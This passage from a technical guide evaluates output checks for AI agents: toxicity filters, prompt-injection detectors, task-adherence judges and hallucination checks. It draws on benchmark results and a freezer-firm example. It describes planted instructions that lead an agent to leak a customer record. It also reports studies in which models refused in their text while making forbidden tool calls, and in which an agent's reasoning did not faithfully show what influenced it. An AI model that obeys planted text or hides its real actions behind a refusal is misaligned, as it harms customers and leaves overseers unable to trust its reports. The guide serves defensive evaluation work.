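| Medium | Medium and high severity | None |
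| High | High severity only | "Most restrictive" |

The Low setting is the strictest because it flags the most text. Microsoft's overview of its guardrails repeats the mistake of treating High as the strictest when it suggests that customers with too many blocked messages may have set the level to High. An administrator who trusts the label and picks High for a children's service would get the weakest protection short of turning off the filter.

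The default is Medium, according to Microsoft. Its definitions and examples show what this setting would do if the classifier followed them perfectly.

| Text | Grade | Result at the default |
|---|---|---|
| "I hate you! You are so stupid." | Hate, low | Released |
| A slur quoted directly in a research paper | Hate, low | Released |
| Instructions for drastic, unhealthy weight loss | Self-harm, low | Released |
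| A request for help with thoughts of self-harm | Self-harm, low | Released |
| A claim that old people should not be hired | Hate, medium | Blocked |
| A historical reference to the Holocaust, without endorsement | Violence, medium | Blocked |

The default is too lenient for the freezer firm, which would not want its agent to call a customer stupid. Choosing Low would stop the insult, but Microsoft also includes "positive characterization or protection" of identity groups in its low grade for hate, so the filter might block a reply that defends a minority. For a museum's agent, the default would be too strict. Microsoft's customers can record flagged text without blocking it for ordinary models but not for agents, which makes it harder to test a strict setting on real traffic before enforcing it.

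### Where the words mislead

Suppose a customer emails a threat to come to the freezer firm's warehouse with a gun, and the agent has to summarise the email for an employee. A good summary mentions the threat, but a detector that receives only the summary may block it for that reason. If the system then requests new drafts until one passes, the employee may read only that the customer is "unhappy with the delivery". In tests by Sabadin and colleagues, a small detector called Qwen3Guard made a similar mistake, flagging about two-thirds of the statements that quoted or mentioned hate in order to reject it.

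Reclaimed slurs cause similar errors. HateCheck, a 2021 set of test cases for hate-speech detectors, includes sentences in which people use a slur for themselves or in solidarity. In the original tests, four detectors judged only about 18 to 40 per cent of these sentences correctly, although they handled harmless swearing almost perfectly. The likely reason is that their training data contained plenty of harmless swearing but few reclaimed slurs.

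An ordinary word can trigger a false alarm. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) found in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* that Google's Perspective detector correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, including one that began "Gay people are awesome". They suspected that their choice of threshold was the cause, because the problem disappeared when they reran the test on the original study's results. The 595 flagged texts probably include posts written by people, because the data contains fewer than 595 model-written texts about any one group.

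A company that checks its own agent has an advantage over a social network because it knows who is speaking. The freezer firm's agent has no reason to use a reclaimed slur or swear for emphasis, so the firm can block such words in any reply and accept the occasional false alarm, though it still needs an exception for summaries and quotations. A travel company whose customers ask about gay-friendly hotels, however, could not sensibly block the word "gay".

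Sarcasm is difficult to detect because every word in it can be friendly. A customer who has just reported a broken freezer will take "Congratulations on finding the power switch" as an insult. Neither Salesforce nor Microsoft mentions sarcasm in its category definitions.

Discriminatory language can also be polite. *SoftHateBench* (2026) tests detectors on 4,745 texts that use reasonable-sounding arguments to blame or exclude one of 28 groups. The texts keep the hostile position of an openly hateful statement and change only how it is argued. Classifiers, general language models and specialised safety models all did worse on the polite versions than on the openly hateful ones. A company whose agent screens job applicants or tenants should worry more about polite discrimination than about swearing, because rejecting someone for their origin does more damage than a rude word, however courteous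 the rejection.

Medical advice on self-harm is hard to classify because the same sentence can help one reader and endanger another. Microsoft treats first aid and medical information as safe and instructions for suicide as highly severe. But the dangerous dose of a medicine could be a warning to a parent or a method for someone in crisis, and a filter that checks only the answer cannot distinguish which of them asked.

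### Error rates on text written by models

Most toxicity detectors were trained on comments written by people. Perspective, from Google's Jigsaw unit, was for years the standard tool for measuring toxicity in online comments and in the output of language models. According to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw will end the service on 31 December 2026 and will not directly help users move to another tool. Researchers will then be unable to rerun experiments that depended on Perspective's scores.

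In *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested Perspective and seven other detectors on text written by language models. They asked six models for positive, neutral and negative statements about 34 identity groups, sometimes adding a jailbreak, a prompt designed to disable a model's safety training. After removing refusals, they had 7,838 texts, which three specialists labelled. OpenAI's moderation service caught 89.6 per cent of the hateful texts, and 80.7 per cent of the texts it flagged were hateful. Those figures imply that it flagged about 19 per cent of the harmless texts.

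The results varied greatly with the model that wrote the text. Shen and colleagues measured detection performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1, averaged over hateful and harmless texts. OpenAI's service scored 0.905 on text from GPT-3.5 but only 0.658 on text from GPT-4. One reason was that 53 per cent of GPT-4's harmless texts contained profanity, compared with 17 per cent of GPT-3.5's. Perspective classified only 46.3 per cent of GPT-4's harmless texts correctly. Business replies contain far less swearing, so false alarms should be rarer.

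Becker and colleagues repeated the test on the same texts and got similar overall results. OpenAI's newer moderation model had a recall of 85.4 per cent and a precision of 82.3 per cent, which implies a false positive rate of about 16 per cent. Becker and colleagues chose each detector's threshold on the texts they tested it on, so these figures make the detectors look somewhat better than they are.

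They also generated new texts, and the models differed much more than the detectors did. GPT-4 and two OpenAI models from 2025, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS, produced no hateful text in 1,836 attempts each, even with jailbreak prompts. The small open model Mistral-7B-Instruct produced 1,253 hateful texts in the same number of attempts. Another language model did most of the labelling. It disagreed with human labels in 12 per cent of a sample of 900 texts, but made no mistakes on the sampled texts from the two newer OpenAI models.

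If a company builds its agent on a model that hardly ever writes hate, most alarms will be false, just as they are when attacks are rare. The check may still be worthwhile, because a single abusive message can do a company a lot of damage and a blocked reply is easy to replace. An agent built on a model like Mistral's would produce much more hateful text for the check to catch.

### Dialects and languages

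Toxicity classifiers wrongly flag some varieties of English more often than others. Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that classifiers trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested newer filters by having GPT-5.4 rewrite 4,616 standard American English prompts for an image generator in five other varieties of English. One filter, built on the same base model as Salesforce's classifier (DistilBERT) but trained differently, wrongly flagged 15.6 per cent of the harmless prompts in standard English, 32.4 per cent in African American English and 43.8 per cent in Chicano English. A harmless description of an unmade bed scored 0.07 in standard English and 0.69 in African American English.

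Kim and colleagues tested whether the filter was just reacting to unusual spelling by adding random typos that changed the prompts' vectors as much as the dialect did. The typos did not have the same effect. Retraining the filter on equal amounts of all six varieties removed the penalty, so the cause was mainly unbalanced training data.

Dialect can also make a filter miss more harmful text. OpenAI's moderation service wrongly flagged only 0.2 per cent of the harmless prompts in standard English, but it also caught only 30.0 per cent of the harmful ones. When the harmful prompts were in Jamaican English, it caught 25.4 per cent. Indian English made almost no difference to the DistilBERT filter's false alarms, and Jamaican English reduced them. Since agents mostly write standard English unless they quote customers or imitate their style, dialect is a bigger problem for checks on what users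 write than for checks on agents' replies.

An agent usually answers in the customer's language, which the toxicity detector may not support. Salesforce supports toxicity detection in English, French, Italian, German, Spanish and Japanese. Microsoft trained and tested its text models on those six plus Portuguese and Chinese, and warns that accuracy may vary in other languages. Neither list includes Dutch or Arabic.

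Sabadin and colleagues measured the differences with HateCheck and its multilingual successor, whose test cases were written or validated by native speakers. They gave five open detectors harmless sentences that resemble hate and hateful sentences without slurs, swearing or open insults. The table shows some results for the two strongest detectors, the larger version of Qwen3Guard and a multilingual model called PolyGuard.

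| Language | Qwen3Guard: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% | 63.5% | 4.3% |
| Mandarin | 23.0% | 24.3% | 61.2% | 5.7% |
| German | 31.0% | 15.9% | 65.4% | 5.5% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

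PolyGuard caught almost all the hateful sentences in English but also flagged most of the harmless ones. Both detectors did much worse in Arabic and Hindi, although PolyGuard was trained on both languages. The larger Qwen3Guard was far better than the small one at ranking hateful sentences above harmless ones in nine languages, but hardly better in Arabic and no better in Hindi.

A company would see fewer false alarms than these numbers suggest, because the harmless sentences were chosen to resemble hate. The detectors also normally judge requests to a language model under a broad safety policy that covers more than hate speech. Sabadin and colleagues all have roles at a company that develops a rival kind of detector, so they have an interest in the result, but they used public test cases and released their code.

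A low false positive rate in a language can be a sign that the detector barely works in that language. Sabadin and colleagues also tested a word list whose Hindi entries were in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi, while the test sentences were in Latin letters. The list flagged nothing in Hindi, so it raised no false alarms but missed all the hateful sentences. A company that looked only at complaints about wrongly blocked messages would have concluded that the filter worked best for its Hindi-speaking customers.

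Detecting differences in error rates between languages takes a fairly large test. If a detector has a true error rate of 10 per cent in each of ten languages and a company tests 100 cases per language, the best and worst results will differ by an average of 9.2 percentage points by chance alone. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that a company needs about 200 cases per language for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that one language is 10 points worse than the rest, and about 800 for a difference of 5 points. It needs that many cases of both harmless and toxic language, because a detector can do well on one and badly on the other.

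## Detecting that an agent has followed injected instructions

Companies use the name "injection detection" for checks that look for three different things.

| What the detector looks for | Where it looks | Example at the freezer firm |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions | The text the agent reads | The stranger's line in the comments field |
| Instruction-like text repeated in the output | The reply, or the inputs of a tool call | A draft that copies the stranger's line |
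| Behaviour that departs from the user's request | The tool calls and the reply, compared with the request | A query for ten unrelated customers |

Injected instructions are present before the model responds, so finding them is a task for an input check. An output check can look only for text repeated from those instructions or behaviour that departs from the user's request. Repeated text is a weak sign because an agent can follow an instruction without quoting it. An agent may also quote a suspicious line to warn the user about it, and blocking that reply would suppress the warning.

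An agent may ignore an instruction planted in its input, so finding one does not show that the agent followed it. A model may also follow an instruction that it can recognise as an attack. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a test of injection detection on web pages, evaluated fifteen models both as agents and as detectors. In 74 per cent of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model flagged the attack when its only task was detection. A separate check can therefore help even if it runs on the same model as the agent, but it would have missed about a quarter of the successful attacks in this test.

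### The same output, authorised or planted

A short argument shows why the output alone cannot always settle whether an agent has followed an injection:

1. Whether an instruction is an injection depends on who wrote it and what authority that person has over the agent.
2. An output check receives mainly the output, which does not record who wrote the instruction behind it.
3. An authorised instruction and a planted one can lead to exactly the same output.
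4. A check that receives only the output must then give the same verdict in both cases, and one of the verdicts will be wrong.

Suppose that on Monday the freezer firm's sales manager tells the agent to forward a university laboratory's customer record to a repair contractor. The agent calls the email tool with the contractor's address and the record. On Tuesday the manager asks the agent to deal with the newest enquiry, and the form's comments field contains an instruction to send the same record to the same address. If the agent follows it, it makes the same call with the same inputs. A check that looks only at the call must therefore block both the legitimate email and the leak, or allow both.

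Replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a score does not help, because both calls get the same score. If 99 out of 100 such calls are authorised, a perfectly calibrated detector would give all 100 a score of 0.01, which is accurate on average but does not distinguish the leak from the authorised calls.

The argument applies only to outputs that somebody with authority might have requested. If nobody at the firm is allowed to email the whole customer database to an outside address, a check can block the email without knowing who asked for it.

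A detector that treats every instruction in outside data as an injection can flag instructions the agent needs. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) give the example of a tool output with a notice to confirm a change using a code sent to the user's inbox. They found that models trained to resist injections sometimes stopped at such steps. One model had been told to complete a password change without further help and could fetch the code with its tools, but it asked the user for the code instead.

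The freezer firm would have the same problem. It wants its agent to follow an instruction like "Please send the quote to our purchasing department", even though it comes from a stranger. *AlignSentinel* (2026) therefore sorts text into three classes instead of two: instructions that fit the user's task, instructions that do not, and text without instructions. This is closer to what a company needs, but the detector has to know the task.

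### Why models have no firm line between data and instructions

Output checks matter partly because an agent cannot reliably separate its owner's instructions from everyone else's. The NCSC explains why by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a field on a web page. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the contents of the field to the database separately, so that the database never treats the contents as a command.

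A language model does not separate instructions from data, because it predicts the next token from all the preceding text. Developers can mark outside content as data or train the model to prioritize its operator's instructions. The NCSC regards these methods as attempts to impose a separation on a technology that lacks it. It concludes that, unlike SQL injection, prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and it warns buyers about products that claim to stop it.

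The NCSC also describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its access rights for someone who lacks them. Here, the agent has access to the freezer firm's customer database, which the stranger cannot open. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but the NCSC argues that with a language model they can only reduce the risk and limit the damage.

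This reasoning explains why nobody can promise that a model will ignore planted instructions, but it does not show that models must often obey them. The training method that Dhouib and colleagues propose cut the success rate of planted instructions against one of Google's Gemma models from 39.5 to 1.0 per cent on AgentDojo, and the model completed almost as many ordinary tasks as before. However, those attacks were fixed in advance, and an attacker who adapts to the defence may succeed more often.

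The NCSC's point also applies to LLM judges. A judge that reads the stranger's enquiry to decide whether the agent behaved correctly receives its own instructions and the enquiry as one sequence of tokens.

### Detectors that look for planted instructions

For its injection detector, which scores user prompts, Salesforce announces seven types of attack but lists only six:

- telling the model to adopt another role for a malicious purpose
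- trying to change the system's rules or gain extra privileges
- trying to extract the operator's instructions or documents from the prompt
- adding seemingly random characters meant to get round safeguards
- trying to obtain personal or confidential data
- asking for malicious code

The training data combines published collections of attacks with prompts typical of customer-database work. Salesforce's annotators labelled examples, and language models generated more for categories that had too few, partly by inserting harmful content into harmless texts. After each round of training, the team attacked the detector with an automated tool and used the results to improve the next version. Salesforce describes the detector as highly accurate but publishes no recall or false positive rate.

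Most of these categories describe what a hostile user might type, and at least one depends on whether the user is authorized to make the request. If someone asks for a customer's phone number, a classifier that receives only the text cannot tell whether this is an ordinary request from the sales manager or a privacy attack by a stranger. According to PromptArmor, Salesforce appears to train AI on customers' data while this beta feature is switched on, and a firm would want to clarify this before using the feature.

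Meta's equivalent is Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier in LlamaFirewall, a set of open-source protections. It screens user input and untrusted content such as web data. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* defines "malicious" text as text that explicitly attempts to override earlier instructions, whether or not it is harmful or likely to succeed. This definition is narrower than prompt injection as a whole. The previous version had a separate label for injections, but the new one labels text only "benign" or "malicious", according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Prompt Guard 2* adds that the classifier is not designed to judge a model's responses, so it is unsuitable for checking final answers.

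*Passing the Test You Trained On* measured how well such detectors work on the text that agents receive from their tools. To collect harmless tool outputs, it ran the correct tool calls for tasks in two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench (customer service for a shop and an airline), without a language model. It then planted attacks in the data, repeated the calls, and counted an output as injected if it had changed. A third benchmark, BIPIA, consists of emails, tables and programming answers with planted instructions.

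The table shows the share of injected texts that some of the detectors caught at a false positive rate of 1 per cent.

| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller version | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

Prompt Guard 2 rarely flags harmless outputs. At its default threshold, the larger version flagged 0.6 per cent of them on AgentDojo and none on τ-bench. PIGuard flagged 29.5 per cent of the harmless outputs on AgentDojo, including a message that only confirmed a password update, and would have interrupted about 60 per cent of the tasks.

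The results differ so much between benchmarks mainly because a detector works best on text in the form it was trained on. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. It also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions used on τ-bench, but only as short prompts. When the attacks appeared inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1 per cent of those it had seen in training and 55.8 per cent of those it had not, so training on the wording did not help. Horizon-Labs, which was trained on text that resembles tool outputs, did best on both agent benchmarks, although an audit of its main training sources found none of the benchmarks' attacks.

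Salesforce describes its detector as trained on prompts. Even if the Trust Layer runs the detector on fetched enquiries, a good score on typed messages would be weak evidence of how well it finds an instruction planted in a customer record.

### Harmful content and unauthorised actions

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, tested whether a content-safety classifier would also notice when an agent does something wrong. Ray ran Llama-Guard-3-8B, a Meta model that labels content safe or unsafe, on two sets of agent actions.

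| Test set | Violations flagged | Legitimate actions wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 60 selected tool calls | 85% | 9% |
| AgentDojo: 35 attackers' goals and 97 users' tasks | 54% | 10% |

The AgentDojo figure is 19 of 35 attackers' goals, so the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 38 to 70 per cent. The classifier received each goal or task as a bare instruction, without the conversation or document that contained it. As Ray notes, a reader could not tell from the text of several goals that an outsider wrote them. Forwarding a record to a repair contractor is not violent, sexual or hateful, so a classifier is unlikely to flag it.

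Ray also tested judges that can block an agent's tool calls before they run. A small judge model reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo from 45 to 4 in 949 runs, but it blocked 78 per cent of all calls, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25 to 18 per cent. In a repeat of 389 runs, five attacks succeeded only when the judge was present, because blocking one action changed what the agent did next. A larger judge blocked only 12 per cent of calls, and its effect on attacks was not statistically significant.

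Checking only the agent's text can also be misleading. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, asked six models for forbidden data in fields such as finance and law, often with jailbreak prompts, and scored each model's final text and tool calls separately. In some runs, the model refused the request in its final text after making the forbidden tool call.

Some models refused a request in their text but still made the forbidden tool call, even when the system prompt told them to verify that each action was authorised and to explain a refusal instead of calling a tool. Cartagena and Teixeira counted 219 such runs under that prompt, about 5 per cent of the total. When the prompt encouraged tool use instead, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs and made a forbidden call in 211 of them. It sometimes replaced personal data with placeholders in its text but put the real values in the tool call.

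The requests came from users rather than planted text, so these figures don't measure how often injection succeeds. The model may also have made some of the calls to explore, before it decided to refuse. But a check that received only the final text would have found a proper refusal in all of these runs. An agent that forwards the laboratory's record and then tells the manager it cannot share customer data would also pass this check.

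### Showing the detector the user's request

The natural reply to the argument that a detector can't distinguish identical outputs is to also give it the manager's request and the conversation history. Monday's email and Tuesday's leak then no longer look the same.

Ray tested this reply with 123 pairs of identical tool calls. In each pair, the instruction behind one call came from the user, and the instruction behind the other came from a tool's output. A judge that receives only the call cannot do better than chance, a score of 0.5. Ray then showed three judges the source of each instruction and recorded which call they rated as riskier.

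| Judge's size | Unauthorised call rated riskier | Tied | Authorised call rated riskier | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 0 | 123 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 3 billion parameters | 15 | 108 | 0 | 0.561 |
| 7 billion parameters | 116 | 6 | 1 | 0.967 |

Of the three judges, the one with the most parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) made good use of the extra information, while the one with the fewest did not use it. The test was easier than real work because only the user could authorise an action and the source of every instruction was explicit.

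OpenAI's Prompt Injection Detection check applies the same idea at two points. Before a tool call runs, a language model compares it with the user's goal. In OpenAI's example, a user asks about the weather in Tokyo and the agent calls both a weather tool and a money transfer tool, so the check flags the transfer. After a tool runs, the check compares the returned data with the user's request. It would flag a weather report that came with the user's bank balance, even though a bank balance is not an instruction.

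The check does not flag partial answers, refusals, clumsy but reasonable steps, or related actions that help with the task. By default, it includes up to ten turns of the conversation. In a longer conversation, the message in which the manager gave permission could be left out.

Microsoft lists indirect attacks and task adherence as separate risks, so its customers can check for planted text independently of whether the agent has departed from the user's task. Microsoft's guide *Task Adherence* describes the second check, which is still in preview. The developer sends the check descriptions of the available tools and the messages so far, with each message marked as coming from the user, the agent or a tool. The check returns a yes or no, with a reason if it finds a problem, but no score, so customers cannot adjust a threshold to trade missed departures against false alarms.

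Every example in the guide could happen without an attacker. In one, a customer asks how much data they have used this month and the agent prepares to change their data plan. In another, an employee asks how much leave is left and the agent prepares to book some. A flag from this check therefore means the agent is departing from the task, which could be due to an injection or a mistake. Microsoft gives no error rates and has tested the feature only in English.

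LlamaFirewall combines Prompt Guard 2 with a component that compares the agent's behavior with the user's stated goal. According to Meta's *AlignmentCheck*, this component examines both the agent's reasoning and its actions for contradictions and signs that the goal has changed. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes the component as "still experimental" but reports that it prevented indirect injections better than earlier approaches. Meta uses LlamaFirewall in production.

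Reading an agent's reasoning may reveal a change of plan before the agent acts, but the reasoning isn't a reliable record of what influenced the model. Cartagena and Teixeira cite an experiment in which models mentioned the hints they had used in fewer than 20 per cent of cases. In their own tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes identified a manipulation attempt in its reasoning but still made the forbidden calls.

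Giving a detector the user's request does not guarantee good detection either. *Passing the Test You Trained On* gave two general language models the request and a tool's output, and asked whether the output contained an attempt to make the agent do something else. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the models caught between 54 and 78 per cent of the injections on the two agent benchmarks, well below Horizon-Labs, which did not receive the request. Both models were fairly small, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

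A detector must also be able to use the request. In the same study, a small classifier called Sheltron flagged 4.4 per cent of harmless τ-bench outputs without the request and 69.7 per cent with it. Sheltron's documentation does not describe giving it the request, so the result may only show that the classifier had not learned to use the extra text.

### What the request leaves open

Users often leave out what they consider obvious. In one of Microsoft's examples, a user asks an assistant to write an email to a client about a missed deadline, and the assistant prepares to send it. The check flags the call because the user did not explicitly ask the assistant to send the email. Some users would welcome the pause, but others would consider sending the email part of the task.

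Agents also depart from users' requests without being attacked. *AgentTracer* (2026) compared agents' steps with users' intentions in 100 logs that contained no injections and labelled 38 of 394 steps as misaligned. Manual review found that 25 of the 38 were real departures. The other 13 were wrongly labelled, which gives a false positive rate of 3.5 per cent among the 369 legitimate steps. But all 38 would have been false alarms if they had been treated as signs of injection. *AgentTracer* therefore attributes a suspicious action to injection only when it can trace a path from an outside source to that action.

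Such a check has the most difficulty when the user tells the agent to follow text that someone else wrote. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) describes a user who wanted to download a dataset and told the agent to find the necessary information in a document. Someone had planted a pointless instruction in the document to open ten terminal windows. The check accepted the step as part of the task because the user had referred the agent to the document.

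*PlanGuard* (2026) keeps planted text away from the separate planner that determines what the agent may do. The planner receives only the user's instruction and the list of tools, and works out which actions the task requires. The system blocks a call to any tool outside that plan. If the tool is in the plan but the inputs differ, a language model checks whether the difference is harmless. This works well when the request is specific, as it was on Monday, when the manager named both the record and the recipient.

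Tuesday's request to deal with the newest enquiry gives the planner much less information. The sender might need a price, a delivery date or a copy of an invoice, and the planner cannot determine which without reading the enquiry. A narrow plan would block ordinary replies, but broadening it would leave the decision to the language model that examines the inputs.

A comparison with Tuesday's request should still catch the original attack, because another customer's record has nothing to do with answering a stranger. Detection becomes much harder if the person filling in the form claims to work at the laboratory and asks for its own record, because answering that enquiry might well include sending the record. The request, the history and the tool call would be the same whether the sender really worked there or was an impostor, so the argument from identical outputs also applies to everything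 the detector receives. The firm would have to verify who sent the enquiry to tell the two apart.

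## Checking that an answer is consistent with its sources

An agent can quote the wrong price even if nobody has attacked it. According to Härtfelder, Salesforce's system checks each answer for consistency of content, which could mean any of four properties:

- truth: the facts are as the answer states them
- groundedness: the documents given to the model support the answer
- agreement between samples: the model gives the same answer when software asks it again
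- freedom from self-contradiction: no two statements in the answer conflict

An answer can have one of these properties and lack another, as some possible replies from the freezer firm's agent show.

| Reply | Has | Lacks |
|---|---|---|
| A price copied correctly from an outdated price list | Groundedness | Truth |
| A correct remark about freezer maintenance that appears in none of the documents | Truth | Groundedness |
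| An invented discount that the model repeats in ten drafts out of ten | Agreement between samples | Truth and groundedness |
| Two different delivery times for the same order, each copied from a different document | Groundedness | Freedom from self-contradiction |

A reply that contradicts itself contains at least one false statement, so a check could find the problem without consulting any documents. But a reply without contradictions can still be entirely wrong.

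Software can compare a reply with documents or with other replies, but not with the world. Most hallucination checks therefore test whether documents support the reply (groundedness, which researchers often call faithfulness) or whether several sampled replies agree, and the result is taken as a sign of whether the reply is true.

### Splitting a reply into claims

Suppose the agent drafts this reply to the enquiry about forty freezers: "The freezers cost £4,200 each, less a 15 per cent discount. Delivery is free, and the guarantee lasts two years." According to the firm's documents, the freezers cost £4,200 each, delivery is free on orders over £50,000, and the guarantee lasts three years. The documents do not mention discounts.

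Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, describe a detector that would check this reply in five steps:

1. A language model splits each sentence into claims that make sense on their own. It does not receive the documents, so they cannot influence how it words the claims.
2. Software divides the documents into overlapping windows of 25 sentences.
3. A judge model compares every claim with every window and decides whether the window entails the claim, contradicts it or does neither. A text entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the text is.
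4. The judge compares each claim with all the documents together, because the evidence may be spread over several windows.
5. The software flags the reply if the documents contradict even one claim or fail to support it.

| Claim | Evidence in the documents | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Each freezer costs £4,200 | The price list | Entailed |
| The order gets a 15 per cent discount | None | Unsupported |
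| Delivery of the order is free | The price and the delivery terms | Entailed |
| The guarantee lasts two years | The three-year guarantee | Contradicted |

The delivery claim is the hardest because the judge has to work out that forty freezers cost far more than £50,000. If the price and the delivery terms are in different windows, neither window alone supports the claim. In Yu and colleagues' tests, comparing claims with all the documents raised recall from 65.5 to 71.8 per cent on one set of answers. Recall also rose on another set, but precision fell enough to cancel the benefit.

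The judge can be a general language model or a small classifier trained only to recognise entailment. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (Bouke, 2026) compared several detectors on the same sentences from RAGTruth, a collection of model-written answers in which people marked the unsupported words. An entailment classifier had an AUC of 0.721, a small model trained for fact-checking 0.831, and an LLM judge 0.853. The LLM judge also did best on meeting summaries (0.881) and short answers to questions (0.714).

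Bouke's own method compares the probability a language model assigns to each sentence of the answer with and without the documents in the prompt, so it doesn't need an LLM judge. Removing the documents usually makes a sentence based on them much less likely, but changes the probability of an invented sentence little. With a small model, the method achieved an AUC of 0.717 on RAGTruth, using about one forty-seventh of the LLM judge's computing. It can miss an invented sentence that fits the topic of the documents, because removing them makes that sentence less likely too.

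Checking claims one by one makes false alarms more likely in long replies, because each claim can trigger one. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compared a claim checker's verdicts with RAGTruth's human labels. The checker had a good AUC (0.881) and caught 86 per cent of the unsupported claims, but it also flagged 1,549 of the 5,715 supported ones (27 per cent). The answers contained almost nine claims on average. If false alarms were independent, an answer with nine supported claims would have a 94 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

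The software then repaired the claims it had flagged, editing 83.5 per cent of the answers that the human annotators had found faultless. Another detector had already flagged all of these answers, so they were probably harder to judge than ordinary ones. Deleting every flagged claim left 64 per cent of the text. Rewriting the claims kept 80 per cent but removed fewer errors. Replacing them with sentences from the source sometimes changed the subject. For example, a claim about a restaurant's ambience became a complaint about its menu.

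### A judge that searches the documents

OpenAI's *Hallucination Detection* describes a judge that has to find the relevant documents itself, whereas the claim checker above receives them with the answer. A company using the judge uploads its documents to a searchable store, and the judge searches them for passages about the factual claims in a reply, ignoring opinions and questions. It then reports whether the documents contradict or fail to support any claim, and gives a confidence between 0 and 1. The recommended starting threshold is 0.7.

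For the freezer reply, a search for the guarantee should find the three-year term and reveal the contradiction. A search for discounts should find nothing, but it would also find nothing if the firm did offer a discount and the search missed the page. One passage is enough to show that a claim contradicts the documents, but an empty search shows that a claim is unsupported only if the search would have found any support that existed.

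OpenAI tested the check on 300 statements, which it compared against 15 financial filings from Microsoft, Oracle and Ford. The filings clearly contradicted or did not support 150 of the statements, and the rest were supported or contained nothing to verify. The default model, gpt-4.1-mini, had an AUC of 0.876 and a precision of 0.789 at 95 per cent recall. The median check took about 7 seconds, and one in twenty took more than 43 seconds.

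At 95 per cent recall, the check catches about 143 of the 150 bad statements. A precision of 0.789 means it also flags about 38 of the 150 good ones, or 25 per cent.

Suppose only 5 per cent of the statements in a company's real traffic are bad, instead of half. Of 1,000 statements, the check would catch about 48 of the 50 bad ones and flag about 240 of the 950 good ones, so only about one flag in six would be correct. Lowering recall to 80 per cent would not help much, since the check would still flag roughly a fifth of the good statements. A real reply usually contains several statements, and OpenAI gives no error rates for whole replies.

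Accuracy also fell as OpenAI added documents to the store.

| Size of the store | AUC of the default model | Precision at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MB | 0.914 | 0.851 |
| 3 MB | 0.876 | 0.789 |
| 11 MB | 0.862 | 0.757 |
| 105 MB | 0.802 | 0.722 |

With the largest store, the check would flag about 37 per cent of good statements, and if 5 per cent of all statements were bad, about one flag in eight would be correct. OpenAI says this happens because a search for similar text in a large collection returns more passages that resemble the claim but are irrelevant to it. A company that uploads its entire archive may therefore get a worse check than one that uploads a short, current price list.

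NVIDIA's *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking* describes a simpler arrangement in the company's software. The judge receives the passages the system has already retrieved and the whole reply, and gives a yes-or-no answer on whether the passages entail the reply. This avoids a second search, but the judge will not have any page that the first search missed. The developer also has to switch the check on for the messages that need it.

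### Asking the same question again

If there are no suitable documents, software can run the same question through the model several times and compare the answers, which often differ when the model is guessing. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) describes the two best-known versions of this method, SelfCheckGPT (2023) and semantic entropy (2024).

Suppose the original draft offers the customer 15 per cent off. The software requests ten more drafts. Four offer 15 per cent, three offer 10 per cent and three offer nothing. In the version of SelfCheckGPT that Yu and colleagues tested, a language model classifies whether each extra draft supports the original. A yes counts as 0, a no as 1 and an unclear case as 0.5. The average here is 0.6, above the threshold of 0.5, so the software flags the discount.

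Semantic entropy sorts the drafts into groups with the same meaning, so "15 per cent off" and "a reduction of 15 per cent" belong together. In its simplest form, if p is the share of drafts in a group, the entropy is

H = −Σ p × ln p,

where the sum runs over all groups. With shares of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the entropy is 1.09, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three groups. If all the drafts agreed, it would be 0.

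NVIDIA's version requests only two extra answers by default. If the same made-up discount appears in four out of five of a model's answers, both extra answers will repeat it 64 per cent of the time, and the check will then find no disagreement.

Sampling more answers does not help detect an error that the model makes every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, collected wrong answers to trivia and science questions and asked the same model each question 15 more times. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning. Semantic entropy distinguished correct answers from the other errors with AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92 for four models. On self-consistent errors, its AUC was between 0.36 and 0.54, no better than guessing.

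Larger models made far fewer errors that vary between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, which recur across samples. Sampling cannot detect self-consistent errors, so it may become less useful as models improve and these errors make up a larger share of those that remain. The largest model in this comparison had 72 billion parameters and dates from 2024, so the trend may not continue in current models.

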